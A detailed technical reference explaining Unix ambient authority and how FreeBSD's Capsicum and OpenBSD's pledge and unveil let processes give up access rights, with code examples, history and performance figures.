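# Capsicum, pledge and Landlock: how Unix processes give up ambient authority

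## Ambient authority in Unix and the capability alternative

Capsicum, pledge and Landlock are operating-system features that let a running program permanently give up most of its access rights and keep the few it needs. Capsicum is part of FreeBSD, pledge and its companion unveil are part of OpenBSD, and Landlock is part of Linux. All three operating systems follow the design of Unix, the 1970s multi-user system, including its basic rule that a program may do whatever the person who started it may do.

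Unix lets a program use all the permissions of the user who runs it. That rule suited shared machines, where people needed protection from one another. It suits a laptop less well, because one person runs a browser, a mail reader and a hundred small tools there, and any of them can read every file that person owns. Researchers have worked since the 1960s on an alternative, the capability system. A capability is an unforgeable handle that both names a resource, such as a file, and carries the right to use it. In a pure capability system, a program can access only the resources it holds handles to. Few people run such systems, but Capsicum, pledge and Landlock add parts of the approach to Unix, to quite different degrees. Developers use Landlock, for example, to confine the commands that AI coding agents run.

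### How a Unix program reaches a file

Suppose a user, Ana, types `view /home/ana/photo.png` to look at a picture. The kernel, the core of the operating system, creates a process, which is a running instance of the viewer with its own memory. The process cannot directly access the disk or anything else outside that memory. Instead it makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses.

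The viewer first calls `open("/home/ana/photo.png", O_RDONLY)` to open the file for reading only. The kernel follows the path from the root directory, checking that the process may pass through each directory on the way to the file. Every file has an owner, a group, and separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. Every process carries the user ID of whoever started it. The kernel compares this ID with the file's owner, finds that Ana owns the file and that its owner may read it, and returns a file descriptor, which is a small number such as 3. The Linux manual's *open(2)* defines that number as an index into the process's own table of open files. The viewer then passes 3 to `read` and no longer needs the path. If Ana renames or deletes the picture while it is open, descriptor 3 still refers to the same file.

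`open` takes a name, which any process can try, and the kernel decides whether to allow access based on who is running the program. `read` instead takes a handle that the process already holds. File paths belong to a global namespace, a system-wide set of names available to every process. Process numbers and network addresses form other global namespaces.

### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone allowed through. Its Unix example is `open`, where the caller supplies a path but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. A Unix process's ambient authority is therefore the rights it can use by naming a resource, because of who runs the process, without holding a handle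 to that resource.

This becomes dangerous when the viewer has a bug. Image formats are intricate, and their decoders have a long record of memory errors. *Introducing Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a malicious image that exploits a flaw in libpng, a common PNG decoding library. The attacker's code then runs inside the viewer's process, under Ana's user ID. It can open her SSH keys, her mail and her browser's stored logins, because the kernel lets any process with her user ID read those files. It can also overwrite her documents and send everything to a server abroad. *An Overview of Capsicum* (2015) adds scanning the local system, joining a botnet and snooping on other programs, and notes that all of these need some global namespace. The viewer itself needed only one readable file and somewhere to draw. The kernel allowed the attack because it was designed to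 protect Ana from other users and had no rule to protect her from a program she ran herself.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority also does harm when nobody has hijacked a program. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (October 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its operating system protected files much as Unix does.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because of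 the license, and the debugging text replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse names in other directories, because users legitimately want output there. It cannot refuse SYSX, because someone with proper access may want a file there, and the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct until the staff added the license, and finding the fault beforehand would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Meanwhile, the system's rules for opening files kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they took fourteen boolean operators.

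He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its invoker and its license, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, so the compiler could open the debugging file with only the invoker's authority. This worked for the compiler, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and authority also covered things other than files.

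With capabilities, the compiler would hold one handle to the statistics file, receive another from the user for the debugging output, and write to each file through its own handle. A user without access to BILL would have no handle to it to pass, and supplying only its name would not work. Miller and colleagues identify two parts of this remedy. The program must select which authority it uses, so that it can use each one only for its intended purpose, and naming a resource must be inseparable from having the right to it. Selection alone is not enough, because a program that can tell its authorities apart but tries all of them on every access still has the compiler's original problem.

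Ordinary Unix can already do something close to this. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, rework the story with file descriptors. A small launcher opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler, which writes to it by number. If the launcher has only the user's rights, the attempt to open BILL fails before the compiler starts. Unix shells do the same when a user types `sort < names.txt`. The shell opens the file, and `sort` reads from a descriptor without receiving the file's name.

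### How close a file descriptor comes to a capability

A process cannot forge a descriptor. The number 3 refers to an entry in a table that the kernel keeps for that process, and a process gains nothing by using 7 if its table has no entry 7. Child processes inherit copies of their parent's descriptors, and by default these stay open when a process uses the `execve` call to run a different program. Unrelated processes can also exchange descriptors over a Unix domain socket, which is a channel between processes on one machine. Arch Linux's *UNIX(7)* manual page explains that the message carries a reference to the open file, so the receiver will probably see a different number for it. The receiver needs no permission of its own on the file. Miller and colleagues therefore call descriptors "nearly, but not quite" equivalent to object capabilities, their term for the pure form.

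Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, their fuller 2010 paper on the FreeBSD system, note that a read-only descriptor still permits `fchmod`, the call that changes a file's permissions. For this call, the kernel checks whether the process's user owns the file, not how the process opened it. Hijacked code in Ana's viewer could therefore use her authority as the picture's owner to make it writable by everybody, even through a descriptor opened only for reading.

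The channel used to pass descriptors is another weak point. In a pure capability system, one program can pass a handle to another only if it already holds a handle to that other program. On Unix, Miller and colleagues observe, ordinary access rules govern who can connect to the socket. Linux checks write permission on a socket that has a path in the file system, but permissions have no meaning for sockets in its separate "abstract" namespace. Descriptors can also leak, because any that a programmer forgets to mark for closing pass by default to whatever program the process runs next.

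The largest shortfall lies outside the descriptor. However well a process manages its handles, it can always call `open` and get more.

Unix documentation uses the word "capability" in three ways. The first is the handle just described, and "capability" without a qualifier always means that here. Linux capabilities are named parts of the privilege of root, the all-powerful administrator account. For example, `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the owner of any file on the system. Linux capabilities come from a withdrawn draft of the POSIX standard, and a process that has one uses it ambiently, without a handle to anything. According to *An Overview of Capsicum*, so much Linux behaviour depends on `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` that it comes close to full root power. Capsicum's documentation uses "capability" in a third, narrower sense, for a file descriptor whose permitted operations a program has restricted.

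### Why the older tools did not suffice

Unix administrators could confine programs long before 2010. The best-known method is `chroot`, which changes the directory a process sees as the root of the file system, so `/etc/passwd` refers to a file inside a chosen folder. The Linux manual's *chroot(2)* warns that the call is not meant for any security purpose. It leaves descriptors to outside files open, and a process can sometimes climb out if somebody moves a folder out of the new root at the wrong moment. It also does not restrict network access. Because it requires privilege, Ana's viewer could not use it unaided. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, worked around this on Linux with a helper program that ran with root's rights whoever started it. Watson and colleagues point out that a flaw in the helper could do more damage than the browser flaws it guarded against.

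Running programs under separate user accounts protects them from each other in the same way that Unix protects users from each other. Android does this for applications. But every account has some ambient authority, and switching a process to another account normally requires root privileges. Chromium tried a similar approach on Windows by running its page-rendering processes as, in effect, an anonymous user. These processes could still access objects without an access list, including network sockets and USB sticks with the old FAT file system. The implementation took 22,350 lines of code.

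Privilege separation divides a program into cooperating processes, so that the part that parses untrusted data has fewer rights than the part that opens files or configures the network. OpenSSH, the standard remote-login software, made the pattern familiar. The kernel still has to restrict the less privileged process. `dhclient`, the FreeBSD program that obtains network addresses, was already split this way and used `chroot` and a change of account to confine its less privileged process. Watson and colleagues found that this process could still send arbitrary messages to the system log, alter the record of address leases and use a raw network socket in many ways that it did not need.

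With mandatory access control, an administrator writes a policy that the kernel enforces on programs whether or not they cooperate. SELinux is the main example on Linux. According to *An Overview of Capsicum*, the great advantage of this method is that nobody has to change the program. The drawback for Ana is that someone else, with administrator's rights, has to write the policy and update it for each new version of the code. Policy writers who fear breaking a program also tend to grant too much access. The Chromium policy from Fedora, a Linux distribution, let all the browser's sandboxes read every file in `/etc` and put them in a single category, so code from a malicious website could interfere with the process showing a bank's page. These comparisons come from Capsicum's own designers and describe software from 2010. Details have changed since, but the method itself still requires an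 administrator.

Linux also has seccomp, which lets a process filter its own system calls. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each call. It can check only the call's number and its plain arguments, and it cannot follow pointers. Because `open` receives a path as a pointer to text in memory, a filter can forbid `open` altogether but cannot allow it for one folder and refuse it for another. Filters are kept from reading that text because another thread could change it between the check and the use. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents the filter as a component for people who build sandboxes.

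### Five tests

Hardy wrote that some systems had added capabilities to traditional mechanisms and sometimes got more of the combined disadvantages than of the advantages. He thought capabilities had to be the foundation, so he would have been sceptical of Capsicum, in which Watson and colleagues bet that programmers will adopt the capability discipline a piece at a time if their existing Unix code keeps working. The five tests below, drawn mostly from the object-capability literature, are this reference's working criteria for judging who was right. Miller and colleagues list seven properties, which divide the subject differently.

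1. A process can reach a resource only through a handle that it holds. This combines their "No Designation Without Authority" and "No Ambient Authority". The former implies the latter, because every request has to designate something, and if the designation always brings the right with it, no right is left over for the kernel to apply unasked.
2. A holder can narrow a handle, making a weaker one from a stronger one and never the reverse. Without this, a program that needs to read a file has to hold whatever else the handle happens to allow.
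3. A holder can pass a handle on. Miller and Shapiro argue that one should judge access control partly by how well it distributes the rights that cooperation needs while limiting their spread. A sandbox that can receive nothing after it starts is safe, but many programs cannot live in it.
4. The process cannot undo the restriction. A pure capability system has no need of this test, since its programs begin with no ambient authority to recover. A Unix process begins with plenty, and if it could take its rights back, so could the code that hijacked it.
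5. The restriction carries over to programs that the process launches later. Otherwise an attacker inside the viewer would simply start a shell. Unix makes this harder than it sounds, because some programs, known as setuid programs, run with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, and launching one can add authority.

The five tests don't cover whether a system also rations memory and processor time through handles, as a pure capability system does, or whether a holder can withdraw a handle after passing it on. Miller and colleagues make withdrawal possible by having the holder pass an intermediary instead, which the holder can later switch off.

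As a baseline, an unmodified Unix process can easily pass file descriptors to other processes. It can choose between reading and writing when it opens a file, but it cannot reduce the descriptor's rights afterwards. Any process that can call `open` on a path also fails the requirement that a process access resources only through descriptors it holds.

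## Capsicum in FreeBSD

Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0. Robert Watson and Jonathan Anderson developed it at the University of Cambridge with Ben Laurie and Kris Kennaway of Google, and FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page also lists Pawel Jakub Dawidek as an author. Capsicum builds on the file descriptor, which was already close to being a capability, and fixes its two main faults. A Unix process can always call `open` to get more descriptors, so Capsicum adds capability mode, an irreversible state in which the kernel refuses requests that rely on global names. A descriptor also allows more than its holder needs, so Capsicum adds descriptor rights, which limit what a process can do through each descriptor.

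Ana's picture viewer could use both with a few extra lines. Without error checks, the important part looks like this:

```c
fd = open("/home/ana/photo.png", O_RDONLY);
cap_rights_init(&rights, CAP_READ);
cap_rights_limit(fd, &rights);
cap_enter();
decode(fd);
```

The viewer opens the picture while it still has Ana's authority. It limits the descriptor to reading, gives up that authority, and only then runs the decoder on data that an attacker may have written. In a pure capability system, programs can receive handles only from other programs, in a chain that begins with one all-powerful handle when the machine starts. An ordinary FreeBSD program can instead collect its own handles by name before it enters capability mode, as *An Overview of Capsicum* points out.

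### Entering capability mode

`cap_enter` takes no arguments. It sets one flag in the process's credential, a kernel record that includes the user ID. FreeBSD has no call that clears the flag, and calling `cap_enter` again does nothing. Code that hijacks the viewer's decoder therefore cannot regain Ana's full authority through any permitted request.

Child processes inherit the flag, and it stays set when a process runs a different program. In capability mode, a process can start a program only through `fexecve`, which takes a descriptor for the program file instead of a path. If that program is setuid, the kernel does not add its owner's rights, so a process cannot use it to escape the restrictions. Watson and colleagues chose this rule because many earlier security extensions had interacted badly with Unix's own rules and created new vulnerabilities. Setuid programs can still call `cap_enter`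 to confine themselves.

`cap_enter` limits what a process can obtain afterwards, but the process keeps everything it already has. If the viewer had read Ana's SSH key into memory earlier, the hijacked decoder could still find it. FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)* warns programmers about memory and other inherited rights, and recommends using `fexecve` to start the sandboxed code with as few of them as possible. The 2010 prototype included a library, libcapsicum, that created a new process, closed every descriptor the programmer had not chosen to pass on, and replaced the process's memory. A programmer also has to check the result of `cap_enter`, because the call fails with `ENOSYS` on a kernel built without capability mode, and a program that ignores the error keeps running with its full authority.

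Watson and colleagues counted eleven global namespaces in FreeBSD. Five of them matter to most programs:

| Global namespace | What an ordinary process can name | What a process in capability mode can still use |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | Any file | Paths below a directory whose descriptor it holds |
| Process numbers | Any process | Its own number, and descriptors for its children |
| Network addresses | Any address and port | Sockets that it already holds, and connections that arrive on them |
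| POSIX shared memory | Any named memory object | Anonymous objects, which have only a descriptor |
| `sysctl` parameters | Over 15,000 system settings and statistics | About 60 that developers have approved |

The other six are System V shared memory and message queues, system clocks, processor sets, jails (FreeBSD's virtualised environments), file system IDs and NFS file handles. A sandbox designer could easily miss the last of these. NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network, identifies each file by a number, and FreeBSD lets local programs use these numbers too. If capability mode closed only file paths, a process might open a file without using its path. Capability mode also has to block device files that give access to physical memory and calls that control the whole machine, such as `reboot` and `kldload`, which loads new code into the kernel.

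Capsicum restricts `sysctl` by parameter, because the same call reports harmless facts about a process's own memory layout and also lets a program monitor the machine's network connections. In 2010 the developers approved about 30 of 3,000 parameters and blocked the rest. The CAPSICUM(4) page of January 2026 puts the figure at about 60 of more than 15,000, so the approved share has fallen from about 1% to 0.4%.

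When a process in capability mode tries to use a global name, the call fails with `ECAPMODE` and the process keeps running. The 2010 paper used a single new error, `ENOTCAPABLE`, for every refusal. *A Taste of Capsicum*, the shorter journal version, has separate errors for using a global name and for using a descriptor without the necessary right. `ENOTCAPABLE` now covers only the second case.

Capability mode thus comes close to passing the first of the five tests, that a process can access resources only through handles it holds. Hijacked code can still read the approved `sysctl` parameters. It can also occupy the processor and allocate memory, because FreeBSD does not represent either by a descriptor.

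### Rights on a single descriptor

Closing the namespaces alone would still have let a process call `fchmod` on a read-only descriptor. Some systems solve this kind of problem with a separate kind of handle. Mac OS X, for example, gives each program both ordinary descriptors and Mach ports, which are capabilities from a different operating system tradition. Watson and colleagues thought that two sets of handles confused developers, and they wanted existing Unix calls to keep working, so they attached rights to descriptors instead.

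The 2010 design had about 60 rights. Pure message-passing systems typically need two, for sending and receiving, while mandatory access control systems have hundreds of separate checks. The designers aimed for a middle ground by matching rights to the kinds of operation a program performs on a descriptor, so that calls with the same meaning need the same rights.

When the viewer calls `read` on descriptor 3, the kernel's code for `read` passes the number 3 to an internal function, `fget`, along with the rights that reading requires. `fget` finds entry 3 in the process's table and checks that it has those rights. If it does, `fget` returns the open file and `read` continues. Otherwise the call fails with `ENOTCAPABLE`. A hijacked decoder that calls `fchmod` on the picture gets this error, because the descriptor has `CAP_READ` but not `CAP_FCHMOD`. Every system call that takes a descriptor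 has to turn the number into an object, so the designers could put the check in one place. They also made the list of required rights a compulsory argument of `fget`, so the compiler would report any kernel code they had forgotten to update.

Programs originally reduced rights with `cap_new`, which took a descriptor and returned a second one that wrapped the first and had fewer rights. According to the conference slides by Watson and colleagues, using `cap_new` on an existing capability restricted it further without forming a chain of wrappers. But the program still held the original descriptor and had to close it. The successor to `cap_new`, `cap_rights_limit`, reduces the rights of an existing descriptor directly. FreeBSD's *cap_rights_limit* (2013), an early manual page for the new call, is dated 23 February 2013. A later edition, *CAP_RIGHTS_LIMIT(2)*, dates the call to FreeBSD 8.3, which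 is hard to reconcile with Ubuntu's *cap_enter*, a copy of the FreeBSD 9.2 manual page that still refers to `cap_new`. The call more likely dates from early 2013.

A new descriptor from `open` starts with every right, so programs that don't use Capsicum behave as before. `cap_rights_limit` can only remove rights, and a request to add one fails with `ENOTCAPABLE`. A process can continue to limit its descriptors after it enters capability mode. The example in the manual opens a file for reading and writing, enters capability mode and then limits the descriptor to `CAP_READ`. The next `write` fails and the next `read` succeeds.

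Capsicum attaches rights to each descriptor rather than to the open file behind it. Ana's viewer could copy descriptor 3, limit the copy to reading and send it to a helper process, while keeping a descriptor with more rights for itself. According to a comment in FreeBSD's kernel header, copying or closing a descriptor requires no right. Capability mode also makes passing descriptors safer, because a process in that mode cannot look up a socket by its global name. It can pass descriptors only through a channel that it already holds or can reach through a directory descriptor.

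Capsicum differs from a pure capability system in that its checks add to the ordinary Unix permission checks instead of replacing them. If Ana's viewer sends a descriptor with `CAP_FCHMOD` to a process that runs as another user, that process still cannot change the file's permissions, because it does not own the file. Some operations therefore depend on the user ID as well as the descriptor right. *An Overview of Capsicum* presents this as a trade-off in which Capsicum is a less pure capability system but the old security rules keep working exactly as before.

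FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)* now lists about eighty names for rights, several of them shorthand for combinations. Some are recent, such as the pair for inotify, an interface for watching files for changes. Others have changed meaning. In the 2010 paper, `pread`, which reads from any position in a file, needed only `CAP_READ`, while plain `read` also needed `CAP_SEEK` because it moves the current position. Now `read` needs only `CAP_READ` and `pread` also needs `CAP_SEEK`, so a program with `CAP_READ` alone can read a file only from the current position onwards.

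`ioctl` is harder to divide up because programs use this single call for thousands of device-specific commands. According to the manual page, it has "enormous scope" that can extend to the whole system. A program can therefore use `cap_ioctls_limit` to permit only named commands, and `cap_fcntls_limit` to do the same for `fcntl`, which also has many functions.

### Directory descriptors and `openat`

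Many programs cannot open everything they need in advance. A program may load a library only when a user asks for a certain feature, and the files a web server needs depend on which pages visitors request. Unix already had a suitable call, `openat`, which takes a directory descriptor and a path and looks up the path starting from that directory.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the rule with a process that holds descriptor 4, a capability for `/lib`. In capability mode, `openat(4, "libc.so.7")` succeeds because the file is below `/lib`, while `openat(4, "../etc/passwd")` fails because the path leads outside it. `openat(4, "/etc/passwd")` also fails, although on ordinary Unix an absolute path makes `openat` ignore the descriptor and start from the root. The process also cannot use `AT_FDCWD`, which stands for the current directory, because no descriptor would then limit the search.

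A directory descriptor thus gives a process access to a whole branch of the file system. In the paper's example, the Apache web server gives one worker process the branch for one site and another the branch for a different site. Each worker then opens its own files at normal speed, without relying on a more privileged process to open each one.

A file opened through a directory descriptor inherits that descriptor's rights. This prevents a process from gaining rights by opening files, but the directory descriptor must have every right needed for any file below it. If a worker reads a hundred files and writes to one, using a single directory descriptor would let it write to all of them. A separate process can restrict access more tightly by opening each file, reducing the new descriptor's rights and passing it to the worker, but *An Overview of Capsicum* describes this arrangement as much more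 complex.

#### Why the 2010 design refused ".."

In 2010, a process in capability mode could not use `..` in a path, even one like `fonts/../icons/a.png` that never leaves the starting directory. Watson and colleagues rejected a rule that would have allowed `..` except at the top of the branch, because a process can rearrange the directories while the kernel is searching them.

Suppose a sandbox holds descriptors for two directories, `/home/ana/in` and `/home/ana/out`. One thread asks the kernel to open `sub/../../.ssh/id_rsa` relative to `in`. The kernel enters `in/sub`, and a second thread then moves `sub` from `in` to `out`. The kernel follows the first `..` and arrives in `out`. The obvious rule, which blocks `..` only at `in`, lets the search continue. The second `..` leads to `/home/ana`, and the kernel opens Ana's private key. Two cooperating sandboxes could do the same with one descriptor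 each. `chroot` had suffered from similar escapes.

The designers considered blocking certain renames or adding locks, but thought both riskier than refusing `..` entirely, and accepted "some cost to flexibility". The refusal lasted until 2 November 2016, when Belousov changed the FreeBSD kernel to record each directory it passes through during a search and allow `..` only if it leads to a directory on that list (Belousov, 2016, *svn commit*). In the example, the list contains `in` and `in/sub`. After the move, the first `..` leads to `out`, which is not on the list, so the search fails. Belousov credited the idea to Watson.

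He left the feature off by default until developers had verified it further, and excluded file systems on other machines because a remote server might cooperate with a local process to help it escape. A later change turned on both local and remote lookups. In the FreeBSD review of that change, one developer asked whether remote lookups should be on by default. Another saw no reason against it, "at least in head", the development version, and was unsure about the original concern over cooperating clients. Administrators can still turn either setting off.

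The rules in FreeBSD's current *open(2)* page also cover symbolic links, which are files that redirect a search to another path. A link inside the branch cannot lead the search to an absolute path or out of the branch through `..`. Programs can apply the same rules outside capability mode by passing the flag `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`. A 2023 correction to the page includes a trace in which the kernel refuses both `../../` and `/etc/passwd` when a process with ordinary authority uses this flag. The flag would help a program like Hardy's compiler, which has its own authority and accepts file names from other people, because a user's file name could not lead it outside a chosen directory.

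### Where the kernel applies the restrictions

FreeBSD enforces capability mode at two levels. A file in the kernel source, `capabilities.conf`, lists the system calls that a process in capability mode may use. The list excludes calls such as `reboot`, which have no safe form. Many other calls are safe only with some arguments, and the kernel services that carry out these calls enforce the restrictions on them.

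Capsicum enforces its restriction on file names in `namei`, the kernel function that handles every path search. This one check covers `open`, `fexecve` and any other call that leads to a path search, including calls that developers add later. A filter at the system call boundary would let `fexecve` through, because the call takes a descriptor for a program file instead of a global name. But the program file usually contains the path of a run-time linker, a helper that loads the program's libraries, and the kernel opens and runs that linker by path. Because the check in `namei` catches this path search, Watson and colleagues had to adapt the linker so that sandboxed programs could still start.

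This placement also helps programmers. The kernel has already read the path when it refuses the request, so FreeBSD's tracing tools can show which file the program tried to access.

People still maintain the list of permitted calls by hand. According to the comment at the top of FreeBSD's *sys capability* source file, developers must audit each call carefully in case it allows an escape. Omissions from the list are usually harmless, since an unlisted call fails. *allow posix_fallocate in capability mode* (emaste, 2017) added a call that reserves disk space for a file. The call already checked for the right to write, and its absence from the list had only inconvenienced programs.

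Mistakes that make a sandbox too permissive matter more. The compiler can check that kernel code passes `fget` a list of rights, but not that the list is complete. FreeBSD's security advisories on Capsicum have described cases where the kernel checked for fewer rights than an operation needed, so a sandboxed process could do more with a descriptor than it should. These faults weaken the limits on descriptors that a process already has. An error in `namei`, or in the audit of a permitted system call, would be worse because it could reopen a global namespace to every sandbox on the machine.

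Programmers can also combine individually correct rights in unsafe ways. The RIGHTS(4) page warns about `CAP_RENAMEAT_SOURCE`, the right to move files out of a directory. If a process can move a file from a directory whose descriptor does not allow reading to one whose descriptor does, it can then read the file. `CAP_LINKAT_SOURCE` creates the same problem through hard links, which give one file a second name. This happens because the rights restrict each descriptor rather than the file itself.

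### Process descriptors

Unix programs manage other processes by number. `fork` creates a child and returns its process number, `kill` sends a signal to the process with a given number, and `wait` collects a child's exit status when it ends. These numbers form a global namespace, so capability mode has to deny access to it, which would leave a sandboxed program unable to manage its own children.

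Process numbers are also unreliable outside capability mode because the kernel reuses them. If a program decides to stop process 1915 just as that process ends and an unrelated one takes its number, the signal reaches the wrong process. Libraries that start worker processes have a related problem, since the main program may receive notices about children it never created.

Capsicum provides `pdfork`, which creates a child process and gives the parent a process descriptor for it. The parent can watch the descriptor with `poll` to learn when the child exits, and can terminate the child with `pdkill`. According to FreeBSD's *PDFORK(2)*, the kernel does not reuse the child's process ID while the descriptor is open, and it does not send the parent `SIGCHLD` when the child exits. A library can therefore run its own worker processes without interfering with the program that uses it.

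By default, closing the last descriptor for a process kills that process. Pressing Ctrl-C therefore stops a program made of several sandboxed processes as if it were a single process, because the main process ends, its descriptors close, and the workers end too. However, Watson and colleagues noted that processes holding descriptors for one another in a circle keep running, because the last reference never disappears. The flag `PD_DAEMON` lets a child outlive its descriptor, but a process in capability mode cannot use it, which prevents hijacked code from deliberately leaving such a process running.

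Process descriptors carry rights like other descriptors, so a process can give another process the right to wait for a child without the right to kill it. For more than a decade, however, a process could not collect a child's result by descriptor. According to the "Bugs" section of the manual page FreeBSD (2014), the call for this, `pdwait4`, did not yet exist. FreeBSD 15.1, whose manual page dates from April 2026, has a working call, `pdwait`, and adds `pdrfork`, which lets the parent choose which resources it shares with the child.

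### What the checks cost

Watson and colleagues compared an unmodified version of FreeBSD from January 2010 with the same version plus Capsicum, on an eight-core Intel Xeon machine at 1.86 GHz. For each system call, they ran the operation in a tight loop for at least ten seconds and repeated this ten times. They then used Student's t-test at 95% confidence to check the differences. Four operations on existing descriptors show the cost of checking rights, in microseconds per call:

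| Operation | Plain descriptor | Descriptor wrapped with rights | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file status (`fstat`) | 0.532 | 0.586 | 10.2% |
| Read 1 byte | 0.640 | 0.697 | 8.9% |
| Read 10,000 bytes | 1.534 | 1.601 | 4.4% |
| Write 1 byte | 0.576 | 0.634 | 10.0% |

The check added about 0.06 microseconds per call, regardless of how much data the call moved. The percentage overhead is highest for calls that do little other work. The test used `/dev/zero` and `/dev/null`, which involve no disk, so the slowdown in a real program would usually be smaller. Creating a restricted descriptor with `cap_new` took 1.6 microseconds, about 50% longer than `dup`, the ordinary call for copying a descriptor.

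`cap_enter` took 1.22 microseconds, about the same as `chroot` and slightly less than `setuid`, which changes the account a process runs under. Older Unix sandboxes usually called both `chroot` and `setuid`, which together took about twice as long as entering capability mode. Creating a process took much longer, at 269 microseconds with `fork` and 259 with `pdfork`. Creating a new sandbox with libcapsicum, exchanging one message with it and destroying it took about 1,500 microseconds. A version of the compression program gzip adapted to use such a sandbox took 2.37 milliseconds longer per run, whatever the size of the file.

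The designers made these measurements on hardware from the 2000s, and the 2013 change replaced the wrapper objects they timed. The results are still useful for comparing scale: checking rights on an existing descriptor adds a fraction of a microsecond, while moving risky code to a separate process adds hundreds of microseconds or more. The overhead therefore depends mainly on how a programmer divides the program.

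### What capability mode still blocks

The current manual pages describe the same two mechanisms as the 2010 paper. The changes since then have mostly filled gaps, such as `..` lookups and `pdwait`. Freeland (2025) describes what remains unavailable in practice in the BSDCan talk *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum*. He wrote a short program that tries to trigger every kind of violation that FreeBSD's `ktrace` tool can record.

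In his results, descriptor rights stopped the program from writing through a descriptor that allowed only reading and from adding the missing right. Capability mode caused the other failures. The program could not open a path relative to the current directory, send a signal to its parent, change which processors its parent may use, or create a raw socket for ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`. One `fcntl` command that reports details about an open file also failed.

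Two more failures affect far more programs. The process could not attach a socket to a network port with `bind`, or send a packet to an address of its choice with `sendto`. According to the RIGHTS(4) page, a socket can have the `CAP_BIND` and `CAP_CONNECT` rights, but they permit `bind` and `connect` only outside capability mode, because both calls take a global network address. For local sockets, which have file system paths, FreeBSD offers `bindat` and `connectat`, which work below a directory descriptor as `openat` does. Internet addresses have no equivalent of a directory, so a process cannot hold a handle for a group of addresses, such as "any address at this company", and connect within it.

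A server can work within this limit fairly easily by opening its listening socket before calling `cap_enter` and accepting connections afterwards. Each new connection inherits the listening socket's rights. A client that knows its destination can connect in advance. A web browser, which learns new addresses as it loads pages, needs a process outside the sandbox to make each connection and pass back the socket. FreeBSD's libcasper library provides such helpers, so programmers do not have to write their own.

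## pledge and unveil in OpenBSD

The `pledge` system call, introduced in OpenBSD 5.9, takes a string naming the kinds of operation a program will still need. The kernel then prevents the program from doing anything else. A program that needs to open network connections includes `inet` in the string, whereas a FreeBSD program that has called `cap_enter` must get new connections from a helper outside the sandbox. A companion call, `unveil`, was added in OpenBSD 6.4 and hides the parts of the file system that the program doesn't need.

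Capsicum closes the global namespaces and leaves a program to work with the descriptors it has. OpenBSD keeps the namespaces open and cuts down what a process may do with them, by category with `pledge` and by path with `unveil`. For Ana's picture viewer the result can look much the same. Without error checks, the code is:

```c
fd = open("/home/ana/photo.png", O_RDONLY);
pledge("stdio", NULL);
decode(fd);
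```

The viewer opens the picture with Ana's authority and then calls `pledge` with only the `stdio` promise. The decoder can read the picture and draw through any screen connection the viewer already has, but it cannot open another file, contact a server or start a program.

### What a promise admits

The current manual page, OpenBSD's *pledge*, dates from 15 May 2026. It describes the call as dividing POSIX, the standard set of Unix functions, into about three dozen subsystems. A promise is the keyword for one of these. According to the edition of OpenBSD's *pledge* for version 7.8, the developers chose the groups by studying how many programs used libc, the C library through which most programs make their system calls. The groups therefore follow the jobs that programs do. Some of the common ones are:

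| Promise | What the process may do |
|---|---|
| `stdio` | Use open descriptors, manage its own memory, read the time |
| `rpath` | Look up paths, read file details, open files for reading |
| `wpath` | Open files for writing |
| `cpath` | Create and remove files |
| `fattr` | Change a file's permissions and timestamps |
| `inet` | Create and use internet sockets |
| `unix` | Create and use local sockets |
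| `dns` | Look up host names |
| `proc` | Create child processes and send signals |
| `exec` | Run another program |
| `sendfd`, `recvfd` | Send or receive descriptors |

`stdio` covers 71 system calls, including those for reading and writing through open descriptors, allocating memory, creating pipes, setting timers and getting the process's own ID. It excludes `open`, `socket`, `fork` and `execve`, so a process with `stdio` alone cannot open a new file or connection by name. `sendto` can normally send a packet to any address, but under `stdio` it works only when the caller gives no address, which in practice means on a socket the program has already connected.

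`fchmod` is missing from the list too. Capsicum can withhold that call from a single descriptor. Under `pledge`, a program cannot use `fchmod` on any descriptor unless it requests the `fattr` promise. That promise allows the call on every descriptor and also covers `chmod`, which takes a path. A program that needs to change one file's permissions must therefore get permission to change those of every file its user owns. `pledge` cannot narrow a single handle, which the second of the five tests requires.

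A process with only `stdio` comes close to Capsicum's capability mode, but it keeps a few rights that need no handle, such as reading the host name and the machine's temperature sensors. It can also send messages to the system log. Watson and colleagues criticised FreeBSD's older `dhclient` sandbox for allowing this, among other things.

Adding `rpath` lets the process again open any file that its user may read, which in the viewer's case includes Ana's SSH keys. A directory descriptor cannot limit the search as it does in FreeBSD, because an OpenBSD process needs `rpath` to open files by name at all, and `rpath` covers the whole file system. How well `pledge` does on the first test, access only through handles, therefore depends on the string the programmer writes.

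The strictest promise string is the empty one, which leaves a process with only `_exit`, the call that ends it. The manual suggests it for pure computation on memory shared with another process. An image viewer could pass compressed data to such a process and read the pixels back from the same memory. The decoder could use only the memory it already has, because allocating more requires the `stdio` promise.

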